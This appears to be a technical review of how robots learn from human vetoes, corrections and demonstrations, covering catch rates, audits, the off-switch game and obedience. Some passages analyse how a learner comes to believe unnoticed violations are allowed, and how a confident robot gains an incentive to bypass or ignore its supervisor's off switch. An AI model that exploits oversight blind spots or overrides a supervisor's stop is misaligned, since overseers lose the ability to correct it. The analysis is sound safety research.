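Repeated silence adds evidence that an action is allowed only if the supervisor has an independent chance of noticing each time. With a 70% chance of being caught on each crossing, the robot would cross a forbidden tile five times unchallenged only 0.24% of the time. But if a cabinet hides the tile, the robot will cross unchallenged every time, and a learner that assumes independence will become more and more certain, wrongly, that the tile is allowed.

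An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose 150 of the 200 violations are sudden and obvious, such as bumping into a display case, and the supervisor catches 90% of them. The other 50 are slow, such as wearing down tile 7, and the supervisor catches 10%. The supervisor then catches 135 sudden violations and 5 slow ones, so the overall rate is still 70%. Slow violations make up a quarter of the total, but only about 4% of those caught and three-quarters of those missed. The 5 correct vetoes for slow harm are also mixed in with 98 false alarms, so a learner could easily treat them as noise.

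Training then makes the imbalance worse. Suppose each round of training removes the same share of each kind of violation as the supervisor caught, and permitted actions take their place:

| Round | Sudden violations | Slow violations | Caught | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 140 | 70% |
| 2 | 15 | 45 | 18 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 5.4 | 13% |

By the third round, justified vetoes have fallen by 96%, while violations have fallen by 79%. The supervisor is as attentive as before, but nearly all the remaining violations are slow ones, which they tend to miss. Anyone who kept using the 70% catch rate measured at the start would greatly overestimate how safe the robot had become.

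Some evidence suggests that people do respond in this uneven way. *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) found that people detected imminent hazards equally well however long they had looked away. A car about to hit something attracts attention by itself, unlike a hidden fault.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects, which caused no visible failure. People often felt highly confident after missing one. They found and fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small, but the results suggest that seeing a failure improves supervision only briefly.

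### What the remedies need to know

The simplest way to correct for people stepping in late is a delay window, which counts the last steps before a takeover as bad, as in Expert Intervention Learning. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which the bad stretch continues into the takeover and ends only shortly before the driver hands back control, because not all of the driving during a rescue is good.

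To set the window, the designer needs to know how late supervisors step in, including the slow ones. Zhu and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on simulated driving with human supervisors, using windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, and so did treating every step not labelled bad as good. The 30-step window seemed to contain both good and bad steps, so they settled on labelling only the steps outside it as good.

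In their own method, the supervisor rates each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they could no longer prevent. The program learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. It infers that a stretch that led to a takeover had a higher cost than one the supervisor let pass while being at least as strict.

On a simulated motorway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning. The rate rose to 58% with rough labels in place of the supervisor's ratings, and to 50% without the extra unsupervised runs, so those runs account for part of the advantage. The gains were smaller at a roundabout and a junction. The ratings can't help with a violation that nobody noticed, unless it ends in a crash that the program can record by itself.

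Another option is to model the supervisor's attention and ignore their silence while they are looking elsewhere. This requires a way to measure attention. The NTSB found that the Fords' camera system restarted its distraction timer after even a brief glance at the road, and that it could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. *Looks Fine to Me* found that bodily signals varied so much from person to person that any such sensor might need tuning for each user. The designer also has to know how often an attentive supervisor would notice each kind of harm, since some harms, like the wear on tile 7, can go unseen even by someone who watches all day.

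With random audits, the designer doesn't need to model the supervisor. The designer randomly selects actions the supervisor didn't challenge and has someone check them thoroughly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting the effort spent on audits separately from the effort spent on takeovers, because a robot that needs fewer takeovers may still need more oversight in total.

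The case for audits rests on arithmetic, not on trials with robots. If 0.6% of silent actions are violations, 1,000 audits should find about 6, and if 1.6% are, about 16. That difference is usually enough to tell a good supervisor from a poor one. The designer can estimate the number of missed violations by multiplying the share of audited actions that were violations by the total number of silent actions, and then calculate the catch rate. But the auditor must be able to recognise the harm, and more audits are needed as the learner improves. If one silent action in 100,000 is a violation, 1,000 audits will almost certainly find none.

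A designer who knows the catch rates can reweight the data by dividing each count of caught violations by the chance of catching that kind. In our example, 135 sudden violations divided by 0.9 gives 150, and 5 slow ones divided by 0.1 gives 50, which are the true numbers. Using the average rate of 70% for both would give 193 and 7, so slow violations would still be heavily undercounted. The designer needs a separate catch rate for each kind of violation, and has to remove the false alarms before dividing.

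The correction is also unreliable when the supervisor catches few violations. If they happened to catch 2 slow violations instead of 5, the estimate would drop from 50 to 20. If they never caught any, there would be nothing to reweight, and the designer would have to find that harm another way, such as by measuring the surface of tile 7.

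## Whether interventions reveal what people value

A veto shows that the supervisor objected to something, but not what. Suppose the delivery robot drives quickly past a vase and the supervisor presses stop. The area around the vase may be off limits, or the supervisor may object only to the robot's speed. The supervisor may also have no objection to either, but have mistakenly thought the robot was heading for the vase.

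Suppose these explanations are equally likely beforehand and would lead to a stop with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. To update the robot's beliefs, we multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of what happened under that explanation, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Later the robot passes the vase slowly and the supervisor does nothing, so we update again.

| Explanation | Chance of stopping the fast pass | Probability after the stop | Chance of allowing the slow pass | Probability after both |
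|---|---|---|---|---|
| The area is off limits | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| The supervisor dislikes the speed | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| The supervisor misread the path | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

After the stop alone, the robot's best guess is that the area is off limits. If it then drives through slowly and nobody stops it, its speed becomes six times as likely as the area to be the reason for the first stop. But to learn this, the robot has to drive through an area that it gives a 50% chance of being off limits.

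### Pushes as evidence of an aim

Unlike vetoes, corrections also show what the supervisor would prefer. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extends a 2017 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues about people who push a robot arm while it carries a mug. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way and then return to their original plan, but this arm treats it as evidence that its objective was wrong.

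The aim is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height above the table. The robot knows the features but not their weights. When someone pushes the arm, the program bends the planned trajectory smoothly to fit the push, as in Jeon and colleagues' model of corrections, and assumes that the person prefers the result. It then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent trajectory − features of the planned one)

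The number α sets the size of each update. Suppose a push raises "closeness to the table" from 0.2 to 0.7 and accidentally raises "closeness to the person" from 0.1 to 0.3. With α at 1, the robot adds 0.5 to the table weight and 0.2 to the person weight, although the person only cared about the table. To reduce this *unintended learning*, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation where the person tended to pull the arm towards themselves by accident, this reduced the average number of time steps in which the person corrected the robot from 5.24 to 3.56.

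Ten people then taught a real arm by pushing it. They needed less force and time than with an arm that did not learn from their pushes, and they rated the learning arm's understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other. In a second study, with twelve people, updating one feature at a time caused fewer changes in the wrong direction. The final weights were better when both the mug's height and tilt were wrong, but when only the height was wrong, the arm learned the right height less accurately.

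In both studies, the researchers chose the aim and showed participants the trajectory to teach. The results therefore show that people can communicate an aim by pushing a robot, but they are weaker evidence that the pushes people make of their own accord reflect what they value.

*MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reduces how much the robot has to infer. It starts with a policy that already does the task well and learns only a *residual reward*, the difference between the reward this policy was trained on and the supervisor's. In the paper's motorway simulation, the original reward favoured speed and penalised collisions, and the supervisor also wanted the car to keep to the right-hand lane. The program compares the features of the supervisor's driving with those the current policy produces in a simulator. If the supervisor spends more time in the right-hand lane than the policy does,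 the program raises the weight on that lane. It then adjusts the policy without needing to know the original reward, because the original policy's action probabilities contain the necessary information.

A person supervising the motorway task supplied an average of 654 actions before they were in control less than 5% of the time. A method that started from the same policy but inferred the whole reward needed 1,270 actions. For a real robot arm that had to push a wine bottle near its base, the figures were 423 and 564 respectively. Each figure is an average of only three trials.

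MEReQ also counts the early part of each unaided stretch as approval. In a simulated version of the bottle task, this reduced the number of supervisor actions needed from 3,338 to 2,342, but there was no such reduction on the simulated motorway.

A robot can have a low intervention rate without having learned the right aim, as the simulated lander that never landed showed. But in the simulated bottle task, Chen and colleagues knew the supervisor's true reward, so they could check their policy against it. The policy scored −140 on average, compared with −116 for the supervisor and −158 for HG-DAgger, the best of the earlier methods. As in the mug studies, the designers had already put the relevant feature on the robot's list, so the robot only had to learn how much weight to give it.

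### Why a robot might want a veto

RLIF gives a robot an incentive to avoid being stopped, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

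Suppose the robot plans to drive quickly past the vase, and thinks there is an 80% chance that this is worth 1 and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it waits and the person always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the robot can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person judges correctly, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot believes that the plan could turn out either good or bad.

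The robot benefits because the veto tells it something that it didn't know, although it learns only that U is negative.

The advantage of waiting also depends on the person's judgement. Suppose they make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e. This is better than acting at once only if e is below one in three. If the robot were 98% sure that the plan was good, e would have to be below about 4%. A confident robot therefore has a reason to bypass a fallible supervisor, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also warns.

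A robot that trusts its own judgment over a person's is sometimes right to ignore that person's attempt to switch it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would use the same reasoning to ignore a competent adult.

### Aims that are not on the robot's list

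A robot can misinterpret a correction if none of its features describes what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an arm whose only adjustable feature is distance from the table. When someone pushes the arm to keep a mug upright, an ordinary learning method infers that they care about its distance from the table, and the arm's path starts to oscillate.

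Their answer is to estimate how well the known features explain each correction. They use the rationality coefficient β for this, but estimate it afresh each time. For a push, the estimate is

β = k / [2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest push with the same effect²)]

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, λ is the penalty on their effort, and "the same effect" means the same change in the known features. Suppose k / 2λ is 1 and a force of 1 would have had the same effect. If the person pushes with a force of 1.1, β is 4.8. If they push with a force of 3, mostly sideways, β is 0.125. In the second case, they were probably trying to correct something other than the known features, so the robot hardly changes its weights.

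The same problem affects demonstrations, and the same remedy works. In one test, the demonstrator kept the mug away from a person's body, but the robot's model included only efficiency, the table and a laptop. The robot assigned almost equal probability to all the possible weights, with very low confidence in each.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the known features will sometimes explain an input well by coincidence. If our robot's only feature is distance from the vase and the supervisor dislikes its speed, a push away from the vase will look perfectly efficient. The robot will be confident about the wrong aim until it sees something that distance can't explain, such as the supervisor not intervening when it passes slowly at close range. A stop button doesn't allow this efficiency test, because there is only one way to press it.

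Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot has low confidence that it can explain a correction, it could ask for clarification or, in some assistive tasks, discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it would be dangerous if the supervisor were enforcing a safety constraint, because a correction that the robot can't explain might be the first sign of a hazard that its designer forgot.

### Obeying an order and learning from it

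Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, ask whether a robot should follow an order that seems to be a mistake. At each step, their robot either obeys or does what it infers the person wants from all the orders so far. They prove that if the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the orders, acting on this inference does at least as well as obeying on average, and better if the person makes mistakes. The robot gains this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. A long series of orders shows what the person generally prefers, even though any one of them may be a mistake.

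The result changes if the model is wrong. In simulations, robots that were missing relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct features, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

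Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect missing features. After a single order, a robot with the right features can nearly always find weights that make the order the best choice. But suppose its only feature is speed, and the person orders a medium speed when slow and fast are also available. A positive weight on speed makes fast the best choice, and a negative weight makes slow the best. No weight makes medium the unique best choice, so the order must reflect something other than speed.

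One robot, tested in simulation, obeys its first ten orders and then checks how many of them it would have obeyed if each had been the first order it received. If the number is too low, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

A robot can obey a veto and still treat it as weak evidence about what the person wants. If the supervisor misread the path, obeying delays the robot by a few seconds, while overriding a justified stop could break the vase. Milli and colleagues likewise recommend erring on the side of obedience until robots have better models of people. Demonstrations don't raise the question of obedience, because the supervisor isn't telling the robot to do anything at that moment, but missing features also distort what the robot infers from them.

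### Telling values from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a more general objection. A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn those wants into actions. The paper calls the second part the *planner*, and it includes all of the person's biases and errors. The robot sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of wants and planners could have produced it.

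A supervisor who always stops the robot near the vase may want the vase intact and be acting sensibly to protect it. They may want it broken and always choose the worst way of achieving that. Or they may want nothing and press the button by reflex. All three explanations predict the same action in every situation, so watching the supervisor for longer doesn't reveal which one is true. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

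When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code, so the theory that the supervisor wants the vase broken is about as simple as the sensible one. The reflex theory is among the simplest because it only has to describe the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that the true account of a person is more complex because it has to specify all of that person's biases.

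This objection applies to demonstrations as much as to interventions. The proof assumes the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no amount of either kind of data would be enough to overcome the objection.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the designer must add *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People rely on such assumptions when they judge one another, and so do the methods for learning from interventions. Jeon and colleagues, for example, don't let β be negative, which rules out a supervisor who systematically acts against their own wishes. In the vase example, the assumptions are in the stop probabilities. If we swapped the 0.9 and the 0.3, a misreading would become the most likely explanation for the same stop, at 50%.

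Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss than that of a supervisor who secretly wants the vase broken. Suppose a nervous supervisor overestimates the robot's braking distance and stops every fast pass. Someone who dislikes speed would press the button at the same moments. If the supervisor relaxed after seeing a braking test, most people would say the earlier stops were mistakes, but that conclusion assumes that a person's informed choices are a better guide to their values than their uninformed ones.

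### What each kind of data can pin down

Even a supervisor who never makes mistakes may leave the robot unsure about the supervisor's reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to compare data sources by grouping together all the rewards that would produce the same data, however much is collected. A source is good enough for a particular use if all the rewards in each group lead to the same result in that use.

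Suppose the robot can pass the vase quickly, pass it slowly or take a detour, and standing still is worth 0. The supervisor always demonstrates the best route and vetoes anything worse than standing still. Here are three rewards they might have:

| Reward | Fast pass | Slow pass | Detour | What the supervisor demonstrates | What the supervisor vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −5 | 1 | Detour | Fast and slow passes |
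| B | −5 | 2 | 1 | Slow pass | Fast pass |
| C | −5 | 1 | 2 | Detour | Fast pass |

The robot can't tell reward A from C using demonstrations alone, or B from C using vetoes alone, but with both it can tell all three apart. Demonstrations are enough for it to choose the best route today, but vetoes are not. If the detour is closed tomorrow, the robot should stand still under A but pass slowly under B or C, and it can learn which to do from vetoes but not from demonstrations.

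Neither the demonstrations nor the vetoes show how bad the fast pass is. If it were worth −50 under reward C instead of −5, the supervisor would demonstrate and veto the same things. The difference matters if the detour is closed and the floor is wet enough that a slow pass has a 10% chance of turning into a fast one. At −5, the slow pass is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, and the robot should go. At −50, it is worth −4.1, and the robot should stay where it is.

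More varied settings can narrow down what the supervisor values, as they did for constraints. For example, the supervisor's choices on a wet floor would show how much risk they accept. A noisy supervisor's mistakes can also help, since people presumably make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but only if the robot models the noise correctly.

### Boundaries, rankings and reasons in a new setting

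A robot can learn several things from interventions, including a *boundary* between what is allowed and what is off limits, a *ranking* of the available options by preference, and a *reason*, meaning what the objection depends on, such as the risk of breaking something. A veto gives one point on the wrong side of a boundary, and a correction ranks one trajectory above another. Neither includes the reason, so the robot has to infer it by comparing cases like the fast and slow passes.

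Suppose the supervisor's real concern is that a fast robot could knock over something fragile. The table shows how well each kind of knowledge would transfer.

| Change | Boundary: "no fast driving in this corner" | Ranking: "slow pass, then detour, then fast pass" | Reason: "speed endangers fragile things" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase moves to another room | The robot slows down in the empty corner and may speed past the vase | It applies only to the old routes | The robot slows down near the vase |
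| A plastic vase takes its place | The robot slows down needlessly | The robot still prefers the slow pass | The robot can drive normally |
| A glass lamp appears in the hall | No guidance | No guidance | The robot slows down near the lamp |

A robot that infers the wrong reason for an intervention can also apply that reason elsewhere. If it decides that the supervisor dislikes noise, it might drive quickly but quietly past every fragile object in the building. A boundary at least protects the original vase, even if the robot doesn't know the boundary's purpose. It would therefore be sensible for the robot to keep the boundary until further evidence supports the reason it inferred.

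Losey and colleagues explain why a learned reward can transfer where a copied movement would not. If a person pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next, because the learned weight applies to distance from any table. In their simulations, an arm that learned this way needed fewer corrections to avoid a laptop than one that only bent its path after each push. But the designer had supplied the features, so the arm had only a few possible reasons for each push to choose from. A boundary can also fail to transfer between machines, as the sluggish and agile cars showed.

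The supervisor could say why they pressed stop. In the vase example, the veto leaves 1.46 bits of uncertainty about the explanation. Testing a slow pass would remove 0.46 bits on average. A truthful answer that identified the right explanation would remove all 1.46 bits, and the robot would not have to enter an area that might be off limits. The answer could also mention something missing from the robot's list, such as vibration.

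A supervisor who misread the robot's path wouldn't know it, but they might say, "You were about to hit the vase." The robot could compare this with its planned path, find that it would have missed the vase, and so learn more than it could from the veto alone.

The robot also needs normative assumptions to interpret explanations. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to what the supervisor says as well as to when they press the button. The robot has to assume that people usually mean what they say and usually know why they acted. Even when the supervisor honestly says "too fast", the robot doesn't learn what speed would be acceptable, and it may need several more passes, some of them vetoed, to find the limit.

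## Comparing and combining the two at equal human effort

A designer usually has limited supervisor time to divide between demonstrations and interventions. Which teaches the robot more depends on how the designer measures effort and how much the robot already knows.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose a delivery takes one minute and the log stores one state per second. A demonstration provides 60 states labelled with the supervisor's action. In a supervised run, the supervisor watches for the whole minute but takes over only once, for six seconds, so the run provides only 6 labelled states. Suppose also that the robot becomes reliable after either 3,000 demonstrated states or 400 corrected ones.

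| What we count | Demonstrations | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled states | 3,000 | 400 |
| Turns at the controls | 50 | 67 |
| Minutes of attention | 50 | 67 |
| Minutes of attention, if one person watches three robots | 50 | 22 |

Corrections look more than seven times as efficient as demonstrations if we count labelled states, but they take a third more of a person's time. If one person can supervise three robots at once, corrections need less human time per robot than demonstrations, although someone who divides their attention will probably miss more mistakes.

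Real experiments have the same problem. In the ring-threading test, ThriftyDAgger had the fewest interruptions of the interactive methods but the most supervisor actions.

### Demonstrations first, then interventions

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of teaching a simulated drone to land on a small pad, with the same number of training flights for each. Four people taught the drone using demonstrations only, interventions only, or demonstrations for the first half of the flights and interventions for the second. During an intervention flight, the learner flew unless the person held down a trigger to take over. Each person repeated this with 4, 8, 12 and 20 flights, starting each time with an untrained policy, and the researchers tested every policy on 100 landings.

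With 4 flights, the three approaches did about equally well. With 8, the mixture landed successfully 75% of the time and demonstrations alone 54%. With 20, the success rates were 90% and 76%, so 8 mixed flights did about as well as 20 demonstrations. The standard errors were large, at 3 to 9 percentage points, because only four people took part.

Interventions alone did worst with 8 flights or more. People supplied nearly as many actions in this condition as in the mixed one, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. Interventions were useful once the drone could roughly fly, but Goecks and colleagues suggest that the untrained policy behaved too randomly for the learner to settle quickly on stable flight.

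The mixture also needed less human control. With 20 flights, it used about 1,570 human actions, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone. At 10.5 actions per second, that is 2.5 minutes on the joystick instead of 4. If the demonstrations were equally long in both conditions, the person flew by hand for about 12 seconds in each demonstration and only about 3 seconds in each intervention flight. But they still had to watch every intervention flight in full, so the mixture probably saved much less attention than joystick time.

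### When a query costs more than a demonstrated step

Li and Zhang count one state in a demonstration as 1 unit of effort and one query, in which the supervisor labels a single state from the learner's run, as C units, where C is at least 1. If C is 2, a budget of 1,200 units covers 1,200 demonstrated states, 600 queries, or a mixture such as 300 demonstrated states and 450 queries.

Their hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that disagrees with any of the demonstrations. It then runs STAGGER, their one-query-at-a-time version of DAgger, on the policies that remain. In the notation of the earlier bounds, and leaving out constants and the terms in δ, the learner's shortfall is at most the smaller of

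R × ln B* / n  and  u × T × ln B′ / N

B′ is the number of policies left after the demonstrations. B* is the number of policies the learner could build by using a different member of the original class at each time step, so ln B* can be up to T times as large as ln B. In the earlier example, STAGGER needed 2,000 queries to choose among about 22,000 policies. If a few demonstrations left only 55 of those policies, the same bound would give 800 queries.

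Each kind of data can also make up for what the other lacks. In an example by Li and Zhang, an expert drives along the edge of a cliff. A wrong action there sends the learner over the edge permanently. Even after a correct action, the car sometimes drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action leads to a rest area. A learner that doesn't know how to leave the rest area stays there until the run ends.

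The expert never enters the rest area, so a cloned policy never learns the way out. A learner that relies on queries alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only about one query in the rest area. Li and Zhang prove that, in tasks like this, the hybrid can match the expert with human effort roughly proportional to the number of states. Either source alone can still fall far short of the expert even when that effort is multiplied by the run length.

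A simulated version had 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100-step runs. With eight demonstrations' worth of data, the hybrid clearly outperformed both alternatives. With only two, it first had to explore the edge, where one mistake ends the run.

On their four simulated walking and running tasks, they took an eighth, a quarter or a half of the labels from demonstrations. When a query was counted as the same effort as a demonstrated state, the hybrid did about as well as STAGGER, and better on one task. When a query was counted as twice the effort, the hybrid did best overall, provided it had a suitable share of demonstrations, which a designer would have to guess in advance. The tests also used only 400 or 1,200 labels, and each run lasted 1,000 steps, so even the larger total would cover little more than one full demonstration.

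### Choosing what to ask for

A robot could also choose whichever kind of feedback would be most useful next. Jeon and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and comparisons on eight simulated 25-by-25 grids, four for training and four for testing. The reward depended on the squares' colours. Before each of ten queries, the robot worked out which question would rule out the most candidate rewards, assuming that the person answered perfectly. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

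Demonstrations were the best choice early on, but their benefit soon levelled off. The robot learned more slowly from comparisons, but its final estimate was more precise. A robot that could ask for both did better than one with demonstrations alone, and needed fewer queries than one with comparisons alone. A likely reason is that after a few demonstrations, the same route is best under most of the reward functions that still fit, so another demonstration would not help distinguish them. With a comparison, the robot can choose two routes whose ranking depends on which of those reward functions is correct.

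In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) added corrections and emergency stops. They simulated a teacher who knows the true reward and measured what share of the possible rewards each kind of feedback did not rule out.

| Budget | Most informative | | | Least informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 queries | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
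| Unlimited | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Stops |

A demonstration shows that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative in each state visited, whereas each of the other signals compares only two trajectories. But unlimited comparisons eventually show which of two bad routes is worse, which demonstrations never do. Stops rank last because each one concerns only the robot's current path, so a stop before tile 6 shows nothing about tile 7 unless the planned path also crossed tile 7. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons beat each of the other signals under mild conditions, but the rest of the ranking comes from one small grid.

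This ranking counts a whole demonstration and a single button press as one query each. In the small grid, it took 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow the rewards about as far as demonstrations did, and most of the narrowing from demonstrations came from the first one. If a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes two seconds, comparisons would be the better use of the teacher's time. Twenty stops still left a wide range of rewards, so stops wouldn't be the better choice just because each press is quick.

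In a larger test with lava, the robot learned a better reward from stops than from comparisons when the teacher chose queries at random. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it. When the teacher chose both the grids and the queries carefully, every kind of feedback came close to the best possible result on new grids, but stops needed an average of 12 grids, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations. With an actual supervisor, the learner's mistakes would largely determine where the stops occurred.

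*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used ten tasks to compare six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. The learner received 10,000 items of each kind, inferred a reward and trained a policy on it.

Of the six kinds of feedback, the two based on groups usually did best, but demonstrations did best on a simulated swimming task. Combining more kinds of feedback doesn't guarantee a better policy. Averaging the rewards learned from all six matched the best single kind on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than a single kind did on average.

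The demonstrations and corrections in this test were more alike than they would be in practice, because an expert program produced both by continuing from states a learner had reached. The learner treated a correction as better than what the earlier policy had done, and a demonstration as better than random behaviour. The test therefore provides little evidence about the main practical difference between them, which is where the data come from. Ten thousand ratings would also take a person far less time than 10,000 demonstrations.

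### How current robots combine them

Robot builders increasingly add reinforcement learning so that the robot can also learn from its own practice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential example, HIL-SERL. The designer first trains a classifier to recognise when the task is complete, and its output serves as the reward. A person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over when necessary. Each batch of training data is half demonstrations and half practice.

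After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks, which included assembling parts of a computer and flipping an object in a pan. Their success rates were on average double those of robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times faster. This comparison shows the value of practice but doesn't separate the effects of demonstrations and corrections. Luo and colleagues report that corrections were crucial for the harder tasks. An earlier version of the system, which used only demonstrations, had handled simpler ones.

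*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and its successors for treating every step alike in a run that a human rescued, so that mistakes can be credited for the success. But the basic method is still in use, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts with 20 demonstrations and continues with practice and corrections.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents PVP4Real, a method with no separate demonstration stage and no reward. From the start, the supervisor takes over whenever necessary. A value network learns to give +1 to the supervisor's action and −1 to the action it replaced, and spreads these values to earlier steps, including those where nobody intervened. The policy learns to choose high-value actions and to copy the supervisor.

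Two robots each trained for about 7 minutes of supervised driving, or 15 minutes including delays. Peng and colleagues compared them with behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human data, also about 7 minutes. The table shows success rates over 20 trials each for a delivery robot in a corridor.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight ahead | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
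| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

In another task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person who turned sharply, which nobody had done during training. PVP4Real succeeded every time and behaviour cloning never did. The cloned policy had been trained on hardly any data showing what to do after losing sight of the person.

PVP4Real changes both the data and the learning method, so these results don't show how much the interventions contributed. Its success seems to conflict with the drone experiment, where interventions alone did worst, but these robots had only two controls, speed and turning, while the drone had four. A supervisor who takes over constantly at first is also more or less giving a demonstration.

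*π∗0.6* works on a much larger scale. After pre-training, the model trains on demonstrations of one task and then practices on real robots. People label each practice run as a success or a failure, and a value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The policy then trains again on all the data for that task, with each action marked as better or worse than expected. Amin and colleagues found that one round of this often produced a large improvement.

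On the hardest laundry and espresso tasks, the full procedure more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The version trained only on demonstrations lacks both the practice runs and the corrections, so comparing it with the finished model can't separate their effects. The comparison also isn't at equal effort, because the finished model had the extra runs and the human time spent on them.

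### Success rates and safety violations

Most of these results concern how well the robot did its task. The table shows how each test treated harm.

| Test | What it measured | How it treated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Goecks and colleagues | Landing within half a metre of the pad's centre | A crash and a gentle landing in the wrong place were both failures |
| Li and Zhang | Total reward | Going over the cliff only lowered the reward |
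| Jeon and colleagues | Reward lost on new grids | No forbidden squares |
| Larian and colleagues | Reward lost on new grids | Entering lava was a penalty within the reward |
| Metz and colleagues | Total reward | No separate constraint |
| Luo and colleagues | Success and speed | A low-level controller limited the arm's movements |
| Peng and colleagues | Success on each test | Colliding and getting stuck were both failures |
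| Amin and colleagues | Success and successes per hour | Spilling coffee or dropping a part was a failure |

PVP4Real's corridor tests come closest to measuring safety at equal human effort, because several of them required the robot to avoid people or obstacles. But the robot trained by behavioral cloning often got stuck facing a wall, so its failures weren't all collisions. Peng and colleagues defined a separate crash rate for their simulated car, and their supervising program crashed in about 10% of its own runs.

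Twenty trials are also too few to establish that a robot is safe. A robot that stops for a person in all 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure.

The car tests by Kelly and colleagues and by Spencer and colleagues did count collisions, but both were very small, and neither compared the methods using equal amounts of the supervisor's time.

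A fair comparison has to count harm during training as well as afterwards. Suppose our robot heads for tile 6 in each of 60 supervised runs and the supervisor stops it 70% of the time, so it enters the tile 18 times, whereas an hour of careful demonstrations causes no violations. If the finished robot then enters tile 6 once in 1,000 deliveries after supervised runs, but once in 100 after demonstrations, the lower rate makes up for those 18 violations after 2,000 deliveries.

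## Corrections, refusals and edits in language-model agents

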